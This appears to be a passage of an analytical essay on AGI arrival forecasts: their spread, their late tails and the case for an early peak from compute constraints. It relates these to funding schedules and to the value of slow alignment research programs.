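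The difference is large for a slow program. A program begun in 2022 that needed 30 years would have about a 3% chance of finishing in time on the 2030 forecast, 32% on the 2040 forecast and 47% on the 2050 forecast. If the 2030 forecast had the same median but a σ of 1.2, the chance would be about 14% instead of 3%.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the exact rates. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes estimating each one, "sometimes no more". The numerical method doesn't always find the best schedule. The model also assumes a single funder, so it leaves out how several funders would react to one another's spending. In a later test that allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. That result supports the conclusion that spending was too low better than any single cell of the table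 does.

### When a funder with short timelines should bet on late arrival

Someone who expects AGI soon might still decide that nothing useful can be done in time, and work instead on the less likely scenarios in which it comes late. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines. In most of the cases they tried it was a mistake, but it was the best plan when these conditions held together:

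- The chance of success is very low now, but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation that is achievable within a few decades.
- The discount rate is low.
- Influence either doesn't become much more expensive or doesn't matter much.

The example assumes a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a discount rate of 0.5%, and a problem so hard that AGI would have only a 0.1% chance of going well if it arrived immediately. It also assumes that research can substitute for influence fairly easily, so the funder loses little by waiting while influence becomes more expensive.

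The discount rate matters because it reduces the value of success in the late years that the wager depends on. At 2% a year, a success 40 years away counts for 45% of one today, and at 0.5% it counts for 82%. If a funder uses a high discount rate, this has much the same effect as giving late years less probability, even when the forecast has a fat tail.

The condition about steep gains also depends on the forecast's shape, though Cook and Corlouer don't list shape as a condition. On their 2030 forecast, the chance that AGI arrives after 2042 is about 9%, so a unit of work would have to do roughly ten times as much good in those late scenarios as in the earlier ones for the wager to break even. With the same median and a σ of 1.2, the chance is about 22% and the required ratio drops to 3.5. Neither ratio includes discounting. The ratio compares the work's leverage (what it achieves in each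 scenario), which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats separately from each scenario's probability.

Conversely, a funder whose median forecast is 2050 should still spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or will soon become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought betting early in this way deserved more investigation because the chance to do it would pass.

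Betting on late AGI makes more sense for a slow program than for the research in the model, all of which raises preparedness immediately. A program that produces nothing for 30 years can only help if AGI arrives late. The model also assumes that research loses 3% of its value a year, which may be too high for such a program. That rate is based on a guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. A correct mathematical theory of agency would presumably stay useful for longer.

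### The cost of being sure of the wrong forecast

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the value of better forecasts. He imagined a funder who gives some credence to a "short" forecast with a 2027 median and some to the forecast then current on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with a 2039 median. The funder plans for the weighted average of the two.

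| Credence in the short forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Nearly half of the short forecast's probability lay on dates that have since passed, but combining the two forecasts is still instructive. If a funder starts out sure of the short forecast and then gives the other one even odds, the funder's median date moves by only three years, but the 75% date moves by eleven.

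Planning for the short forecast when the 2039-median forecast is right loses more than the opposite mistake. In the main model, a funder spends money, and each schedule is scored by its discounted chance of success. If the 2039-median forecast is right, a schedule designed for the short forecast scores 0.127 and the best schedule scores 0.172, so correcting the mistake improves the result by 35%. A funder who makes the opposite mistake scores 0.178 when 0.213 was available, so correcting it gains 20%. In a second model, where a community chooses between building its capacity and using it up on urgent work, correcting the same two mistakes gains about 45% and 18%.

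Cook says in his summary that the larger gain comes from moving from the later forecast to the short one. The scores contradict this, and so does his own discussion, where he says that the biggest gains go to people who are very confident in short timelines and wrong. He seems to have swapped the two directions in the summary. It makes sense that moving from the short forecast to the later one gains more, because money spent in a rush is gone, while a funder who saved too much can still speed up if AGI hasn't arrived.

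Cook found little or no benefit from revising a schedule when credence in the short forecast moves by less than ten percentage points. This is what one would expect if value varies smoothly around the best schedule, because the loss then grows roughly with the square of the error. Being wrong by 10 points loses something like a hundredth as much as being wrong by 100.

The estimated value of a single slow program doesn't flatten out in this way. Under lognormal curves fitted to Cook's quartiles, a program that needs 30 years has less than a 1% chance of finishing in time on the short forecast and about a 32% chance on the longer one. With equal credence in the two forecasts, its chance is about 16%. Moving ten percentage points of credence to the short forecast lowers this to 13%, and moving ten points to the longer one raises it to 19%. Either shift changes the program's estimated value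 by about a fifth, even though Cook's funder could ignore it.

Cook's mixture is almost certainly not a test of a bimodal forecast, because the two forecasts it averages peak at nearly the same time. A lognormal with a median of 17 years and a σ near 1.2 peaks after only about four years, because so much of its probability is spread thinly over the right tail. The short forecast peaks after about three, so averaging them produces one early peak with a longer tail than the short forecast has.

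### Why a budget can ignore the tail when a slow program can't

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, gives the clearest direct comparison of forecast shapes. The paper considers a donor who expects money not to matter after the singularity and wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity were certain to come in five years, the donor would give 20% of the starting fund each year, and if it were certain to come in ten, 10%. With even odds between the two dates, the donor divides the fund in half and applies one rule to each half. This means giving 15% of the starting fund a year for the first five years and, if the singularity hasn't come by then, 5% a year for the next five.

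Dickens then replaces the two dates with a full forecast whose median is seven years. He tries a lognormal curve and a Pareto curve that has no chance of arrival in the first three years. With either curve, he would give around 20% a year at first and less as time passes, and he describes the two charts as not too different.

Such curves imply quite different chances of late arrival. A Pareto curve with Dickens's minimum and median gives a 15% chance that AI arrives after year 30 and a 10% chance that it arrives after year 50. A lognormal with the same median and an illustrative σ of 1 gives about 7% and 2.5%. A 30-year program is therefore worth about twice as much under the Pareto curve as under the lognormal, and a 50-year program about four times as much.

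The rule for annual giving explains the insensitivity. The rate in the first year is the probability-weighted average of 1/t, where t is the number of years until the singularity. A scenario in which it comes in four years therefore contributes 25% times its probability, and one in which it comes in 50 years contributes 2% times its probability. Moving the later scenario to year 100 reduces the 2% to 1%, which hardly affects the total.

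The rule gives first-year rates of about 11% for the thin-tailed forecast, 21% for the fat-tailed one and 15% for the bimodal one, using the three illustrative forecasts with a ten-year median. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, whereas the value of a 30-year program varies by a factor of 18 across the same forecasts.

Moving the bimodal forecast's late peak from around year 30 to around year 60, with everything else unchanged, shows the contrast even more clearly. The median stays at ten years and the first-year giving rate falls only from 15.4% to 14.5%, but the chance that a 40-year program finishes in time rises from 8% to 45%. The date of the late peak therefore matters little for setting an annual budget but a lot for deciding whether to fund the 40-year program.

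Budgets are more sensitive to the early end of a forecast. Cook and Corlouer concede of their second model that a lognormal puts little probability on the next few years, and that a distribution with more probability there would call for a higher initial spending rate. Dickens considered a mixture of distributions, which could have produced a second peak, but left it out because he thought the added realism didn't justify the complexity. That is probably right for his purpose. He also recommends recalculating before every donation, which is easy with an annual budget, but a program that needs decades of continuous work can't adjust as freely.

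Assumptions about money can easily outweigh any of this. The philosopher Will MacAskill estimated in a 2026 draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts it at 30–50%. Carol N's first reason is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than the returns from investing in AI. Two people with the same timeline forecast could still disagree about this, because the dispute is about what money will buy later. In the comments on Dickens's model, one reader objected that it ignores investment returns, which he thought might be 50–100% a year for AI funds, whereas Dickens assumes about 5%.

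### Deadlines that move, and programs that don't finish

All of these models treat the date of AGI as independent of the research. Some models from 2026 drop that assumption, but they work on a scale of months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI developers divide their resources between research and safety. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival from 18 months to about 22. A four-month delay could matter a good deal to a safety team inside a lab but would add almost nothing to the chances of a program that needs 30 years.

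*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main uncertainty. In its model, research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, and each fixed increase in that stock halves the danger at a given level of capability and pace of development. Partial progress therefore has value at every stage.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) is the only one of the recent papers that derives the forecast's shape from a mechanism, which is AI that speeds up its own improvement. If progress consists of many small ideas, arrival times cluster tightly around 17 months, and if it consists of a few large ones, the distribution is wide and skewed to the right. This gives a reason to expect a longer tail when breakthroughs are rare. But the paper doesn't put a value on research programs, and a planner can't use it to decide how much probability to put 30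 years away, because its numbers are illustrations and it measures time from the start of self-improvement.

Another objection is to the assumption that an unfinished program has no value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that human researchers could leave an incomplete agenda for AI systems to continue. The first AI systems to do research would need some direction, and without a written agenda people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. On this view, slow research can be worth doing even for someone who thinks a late arrival is very unlikely.

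The objection changes the formula in a simple way. If an unfinished program is worth a share h of a finished one, its expected value becomes

value = v × [S(R) + h × (1 − S(R))].

With h at 10%, a 30-year program that would be worth 100 units if finished is worth about 11 units on the thin-tailed forecast with a ten-year median, 26 on the fat-tailed one and 33 on the bimodal one. The highest value is now 3 times the lowest, down from 18 times. Nobody has measured h, and it surely varies between programs and with how far the work has progressed. A partly developed theory of agency could leave useful definitions and failed approaches for an AI to build on. For a plan to raise more capable researchers, h is probably close to zero for the first 20 years, while the future researchers are still growing up.

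## Compute trends and the case for an early peak

Some forecasters think AGI is more likely to arrive in any one of the next few years than in any year after about 2030. AI companies have been increasing the computing power (compute) behind their systems at a rate they can't sustain for long, and these forecasters expect progress to slow when that growth does. If they are right, a timeline forecast should peak early. If AGI has not arrived by the time the peak passes, a slow alignment research program would then face a lower risk each year of AGI arriving before it finishes.

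### From growth rates to a peak

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, makes the argument at length. It credits recent progress to larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more thinking time per question, and software that lets models carry out long tasks. All of these depend on compute and researchers. Each year, companies have used about 4 times as much compute to train their models, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute go about 3 times further. Together, these increase "effective" compute about 12 times a year.

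Several of the inputs run into limits around the end of the decade:

- **Chips.** AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, and so on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. From 2029 that might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year.
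- **Power.** AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take that to 40%.
- **Money.** Companies can afford a model trained with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Another hundredfold would cost trillions of dollars, which they could pay only if AI revenue also reached trillions.
- **Researchers.** Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever-larger workforce. 80,000 Hours expects the supply of talent to start limiting growth in the early 2030s.

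If chip production grew by 20% a year and chips became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that takes two years at the recent pace would then take three to five years, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. It expects that either AI will begin to overcome these limits itself between about 2028 and 2032, or the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially.

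Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made a shorter version of this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that limits on chips, power and even the share of GDP spent on training rule out another decade of fourfold yearly growth in training compute. After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest discoveries, "at least under the deep learning paradigm". He concluded that the yearly probability of AGI then "craters".

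Both versions assume that the chance of AGI depends on how far developers have scaled up more than on how many years have passed. In symbols,

f(t) = (probability per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year).

80,000 Hours says the total supply of AI compute is tripling each year, which means a tenfold increase takes about two years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six. If each tenfold increase carries the same probability, this slowdown would reduce the probability per year by a factor of 2.7.

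### One peak or two

A slowdown in compute growth lowers the probability density once, which is enough to produce an early peak followed by a long, low tail. A second peak requires something to raise the yearly chance again later.

Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal", a shape with one peak. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a human can in any white-collar role. A lognormal with a median seven years away peaks at the end of 2029 only if its spread σ is about 0.67, which puts only 1.4% of the probability more than 30 years away. A σ of 1.2 puts 11% there but moves the peak to early 2027. Patel also says that his distributions are "super wide", so "very lognormal" is best read as a loose description of an early peak and a long tail, and it doesn't settle how much a slow research program is worth.

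Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quantified the same idea in 2025. He tied his probabilities to amounts of scaling, so the formula applies to them directly. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Probability of AGI | Further scaling | Points per tenfold | Points per year | Yearly chance if none so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 10% | 10 times | 10 | 3.3 | 3.5% |
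| 2028–2029 | 20% | 10 times | 20 | 10 | 12% |
| 2030–2044 | 50% | 1,000 times | 17 | 3.3 | 8% |
| 2045 onwards | 20% | not stated | – | – | – |

Nesov gives a tenfold increase in compute after 2030 nearly the same chance of producing AGI as one just before 2030. The probability of AGI per year still falls by two-thirds, because each tenfold increase takes about five years instead of two.

Nesov's forecast has one peak, in 2028–2029, and then declines. The 50% he gives to 2030–2044 is the largest block in the table, but it is spread over 15 years, so the average probability per year is only a third of that in 2028–2029. He also expects the early 2030s to carry more of the 50% than later years and puts his median at about 2034, which implies roughly 5 percentage points a year until the median and fewer than 3 a year afterwards. Even if half of the 50 points fell within a single five-year period,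 the probability per year in that period would be half that in 2028–2029.

The last column falls much less than the density does. Someone who held Nesov's view and reached 2030 without AGI would still expect about an 8% chance of AGI each year. His numbers imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2045 or later, rising to 29% if it hasn't arrived by 2030. He attributes some of that 20% to an international pause in AI development.

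Even this much detail isn't enough to evaluate a program due in 2056, because its chance of finishing in time also depends on the yearly chance after 2045. If the yearly chance stayed at 8%, the program would have an 8% chance of finishing in time. If it fell to 2%, the program would have a 16% chance. For a program due in 2076, the figures are about 1.5% and 11%.

The odds in 80,000 Hours' article leave a similar gap. It gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years (roughly by 2029), 30% to arrival after that but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, assuming no major pause. That is about 12 percentage points a year before 2030 and 5 a year from then until 2036. The article says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". A program that finishes in 2036, and is worth 100 units if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, could therefore have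 an expected value anywhere from 5 to 55 units. A note to the article describes a forecast with a single peak, in which AGI is probably less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next five years, and less likely again in the 2040s.

A forecast has a second peak only if this yearly chance, the hazard, rises fast enough. Density is hazard times survival, f = h × S, and it rises only while h grows by more than h² a year. At a hazard of 8%, h would have to rise by more than 0.64 percentage points a year, and at 2%, by more than 0.04 points. A smaller rise in the hazard can therefore produce a second peak if the slowdown is severe.

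The most natural reason for such a rise is a later paradigm, meaning a basic approach to AI that replaces or greatly extends today's. 80,000 Hours observes that fundamental advances such as deep learning or the transformer have come about once a decade. This rate alone doesn't produce a second peak. If the next paradigm is equally likely to appear in any year, and AGI follows at once, it adds a constant hazard and the density keeps declining.

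A second peak appears if the new paradigm also needs time to mature. Suppose researchers start looking for one in 2030, have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and then need ten years to turn it into AGI. The yearly probability of reaching AGI by this route would be zero before 2040, peak in that year, and then halve about every seven years. But researchers are already working on alternatives, and one of them may have begun to mature unnoticed. This possibility spreads the second peak over earlier dates and fills in much of the trough before it. Planners who want to rely on a second peak therefore need a reason to expect the new paradigm in a particular period, and neither Patel nor 80,000 Hours offers one.

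### Whether compute growth is slowing

The early-peak argument depends on compute growth falling sharply around 2030. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) forecasts such a fall, with training compute growing 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Rising budgets have driven much of the recent growth. Once budgets level off, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, which Nesov puts at about 1.4 times a year. When other forum users pointed out that investment would probably keep growing a little and that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink, he allowed that this second round of scaling might end around 2045 rather than 2050.

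Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives a reason to expect the slowdown to come earlier and more gradually. No investor will commit a trillion dollars before knowing what AI will earn, so companies scale up in steps and check the returns after each one. As the steps get larger, companies wait longer between planning a project and using the result.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
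|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

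This estimate is rough. Epoch first says that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but near the end of the article it considers growth of four months "instead of 8 months". It also concedes that developers can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. And the estimate covers a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of that stock.

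Epoch AI's longer report, *AI in 2030*, found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. If current trends continue, the largest models that year would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch judged that developers could feasibly get the money, data, chips and power for this. It also said that scaling trends can't predict when general intelligence will arrive, because nobody knows how much compute it needs or whether it needs new algorithms. Forecasters would therefore still have to use judgment to estimate the first factor in the formula, the probability per tenfold increase in compute, even if they had a perfect forecast of compute.

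The figures for 2026 show very fast growth, with some signs of slowing in the supply of chips:

- **Investment.** In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Frontier AI revenue has so far grown at 5.5 times a year in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, up from 4.7 times in 2025.
- **Power.** OpenAI forecasts that its data centers will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculated in May that 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times in 2023–2025.
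- **Compute.** The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) projects growth in global AI compute slowing from a historical 3.4 times a year to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of lithography machines.

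So far, spending has grown faster than one would expect from Epoch's lead-time argument. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company's compute bill will triple in 2026, to $50 billion. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown but weaker evidence about 2030, because the largest companies have been growing partly by taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, which leaves room for about two more doublings of their share. AI chips' share of TSMC's most advanced capacity can double only once more. Companies can't keep growing faster than the chip supply for many more years, so a slowdown around 2030 looks likely unless the supply starts to grow faster.

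### Three replies to the early-peak argument

The first reply is that growth may continue, a possibility 80,000 Hours itself takes seriously. If AI were earning trillions of dollars, its developers could pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of their costs. They could also finance far more chip factories than TSMC has built with its $150 billion of capital spending over the past five years. The early peak in the forecast would then be higher or last longer, leaving less probability that AI arrives late enough for slow alignment research to help.

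Better algorithms may also make up for slower growth in compute. The table shows how this would affect a program that starts in 2027 and needs 30 years. It assumes a 12% chance of AGI each year until 2030, and that every tenfold increase in effective compute has the same chance of producing AGI if earlier ones haven't. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in compute.

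| From 2030 | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly chance of AGI | 30-year program in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 times | 3 times | 12% | 2% |
| Only compute slows | 1.5 times | 3 times | 7% | 8% |
| Both slow | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 4% | 25% |

80,000 Hours expects something closer to the last row, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The middle row is also hard to believe, because algorithmic gains of 3 times a year for 27 years would make training several trillion times more efficient.

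AI could speed up algorithmic research itself, though. In a comment on Patel's essay, an AI 2027 co-author argued that progress would accelerate once AI became a superhuman coder, so an advance expected in 2032 might arrive within a year of that milestone. If this feedback begins before compute growth slows, the slowdown may hardly matter, which would put more probability into the early peak. In most of the remaining late scenarios, the feedback would have failed, and the yearly chance could be quite low.

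A gradual slowdown in compute growth would remove the trough between an early peak and any late one. Epoch estimates that lead times would make scaling from 2025 to a trillion-dollar cluster take about ten years instead of about five. Any probability attached to that scaling would then be spread over ten years, at about half the density. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, describes a similar decline in stages. It forecasts 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, instead of the 5 gigawatts that the 2022–2026 trend implies, with fairly fast growth until 2029–2031 and then growth close to the rate of hardware improvement.

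The trough matters a good deal for deciding how much to hurry, but much less for deciding whether a 30-year program is worth having. Under the table's assumption, the program's chance depends only on how many tenfold increases have happened by its completion date, so a gradual slowdown and an abrupt one that reach the same total by 2057 give it the same chance. But the total depends on when the slowdown happens. If fast growth lasted until 2035 before both compute and algorithms slowed, the 25% in the last row would drop to 16%.

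### A trend-based date that turned on one parameter

The best-known forecast built from compute trends is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. She then projected how quickly effective compute would grow and calculated when it would reach each estimate. Her median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

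Scott Alexander's blog essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) revisits Cotra's forecast and finds that she was roughly right about spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the rate in Epoch's later data was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

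A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this parameter matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude of compute. The table gives the year when compute growth from 2020 would cover that distance. Cotra's model used a range of distances and gave later dates.

| Algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
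| 1.3 times a year (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| 1.7 times a year (her main source) | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| 3 times a year (Epoch's later figure) | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| 3 times a year, with Epoch's other figures | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for about nine of the ten years between the first and last rows. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a single study of image classifiers, and she lowered its rate because she expected progress to be slower on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark.

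Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's, and got AGI in 2030. In Crox's recalculation, faster growth in effective compute moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, and most of the remaining shift to 2030 came from a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague of Cotra's, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was most useful for setting limits on plausible dates. It set the early limit badly. According to Alexander, Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He cites Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that the model treated algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value instead of a range. A range would have given early dates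 more weight.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, and that her forecast would have been much too late even if she had rounded its figure up. The table supports his second point, because the study's own rate brings the date forward by only four years. The commenter also noted that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she made about five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. This suggests she had more room for judgment than Alexander implied.

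The error matters a great deal for a slow research program. On Cotra's forecast, a 30-year program that began in 2020 had at least an even chance of finishing before transformative AI arrived. With a median of 2030, it would finish in time only if transformative AI arrived at least 20 years later than the median.

Planners could err in the other direction after 2030 if they misjudge algorithmic progress. If compute growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms keep improving by a factor of 3 a year, the 30-year program starting in 2027 has an 8% chance of finishing before AGI. If algorithmic progress instead falls to the factor of 1.3 a year that Cotra assumed, the chance is 27%.

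## What forecasters and surveys say about late arrival

Compute trends are little help in estimating the yearly chance of AGI after about 2045, so a planner with a 30-year program needs to know what forecasters believe about those years. Most forecasters lead with a median, and readers have to find their views on later years in a 90th percentile, a passing remark or the answer to a second survey question.

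### The late part of short forecasts

Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts has a median of 2030, and as Ord reads it in his Forethought essay, it leaves a little over 10% for dates after 2050. Kokotajlo himself gave a lower figure in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group behind AI 2027. He said he would keep his model's median but widen the forecast in both directions, with "say, still 6%" on no AGI even in 2050. He was thinking aloud, and the curve he then drew may have put more probability after 2050. A 25-year program that would be worth 100 units if it finished in time has an expected value of 6 units using his remark and at least 10 using Ord's reading.

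Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote AI 2027, gives percentiles in the same post for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. His 10th percentile is mid-2027, his median is mid-2032 and his 90th percentile is 2085. The wait until 2085 is about nine times as long as the wait until his median. In Ord's forecast the same ratio is about eight. AI that matches experts at everything should come no earlier than AI that can do all the coding, so Lifland must also give at least a 10% chance that expert-level AI arrives after 2085.

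Much of the late tail in Lifland's forecast comes from his distrust of the model. With his parameters, the model put the median in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. He set his own median about a year and a half later and his 90th percentile 23 years later, mainly because the model might have flaws nobody had noticed and training data might run short. Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, when most slow programs would finish, but the project concedes that it would not confidently extrapolate its main trend, the length of coding task that AI can complete, for thirty years.

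The tails look much longer when the milestone is superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. Readers of the project's January 2026 forecasts have reported 90th percentiles of 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2165 for Lifland. These dates are second-hand and call for some caution, but they could fit what the two men wrote. If Kokotajlo gives 6% to no expert-level AI by 2050 and 10% to no superintelligence by 2195, he must give at least 4% to AI matching the top experts by 2050 but still not being superintelligent by 2195. The project's simulations do include cases in which AI speeds up its own development for a while, but the effect fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more compute.

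The project has since moved its medians earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported slightly shorter timelines again. It added two methods of dating the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from these as from the original method, which made him slightly more confident in the result. An earlier median and a narrower spread both reduce the chance of late arrival.

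Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in that update, trusted the model less. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035.

The forecasters mostly recorded medians, so it is hard to trace how these tails have changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. Kokotajlo's went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, then to 2027 and back to the end of 2030. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to January 2035 at the start of 2026. Lifland also left some record of his tail. In 2021 he gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of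 arriving by 2100, which left about a third for later dates or never. A year later he had moved his median to 2050 "though still with a fat right tail", but he gave no figure for the tail.

Ord's own forecast for TAI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, is wider than Kokotajlo's. He defends the width partly by pointing to disagreement among well-informed people. He argues that anyone with a narrow forecast would have to think their peers very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do. His examples include Dario Amodei and Ege Erdil. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A 20-year program would be close to worthless on Amodei's forecast but would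 keep about half its value on Erdil's.

### A panel that expects AGI late

The largest stated tail in a recent forecast comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this panel regularly, alongside superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen if it did.

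The median expert gave 80% to the first question. On the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves out the condition. Putting it back changes the result a good deal:

P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The panel therefore puts about a 60% probability on AGI arriving after 2050 or never. The same multiplication gives a 20% probability of arrival by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the probability that AGI has not yet arrived is about 80% in 2039 and 40% in 2065. The overall median is in the late 2050s if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100, but their median conditional on that was slightly earlier, at 2047.

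These products are approximate because each median can come from a different panelist. Suppose three panelists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two probabilities gives about 86%, 24% and 25% for AGI by 2050. The median of those is 25%, which leaves 75% for later or never.

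If the second and third panelists swapped their conditional answers, their overall probabilities would be 40% and 15%, and the median would match the product exactly. Multiplying medians works when the people who are most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest. That seems plausible, since people who doubt AGI this century would usually doubt early arrival too, but it can't be confirmed from the two medians alone, so the 60% is best read as a rough figure.

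The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the post sets a different bar, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The question also asks what panelists will agree on, so someone who expected a long argument over whether AGI had arrived should have given a later date than for AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* post after readers found an error in how it had handled a question of this kind.

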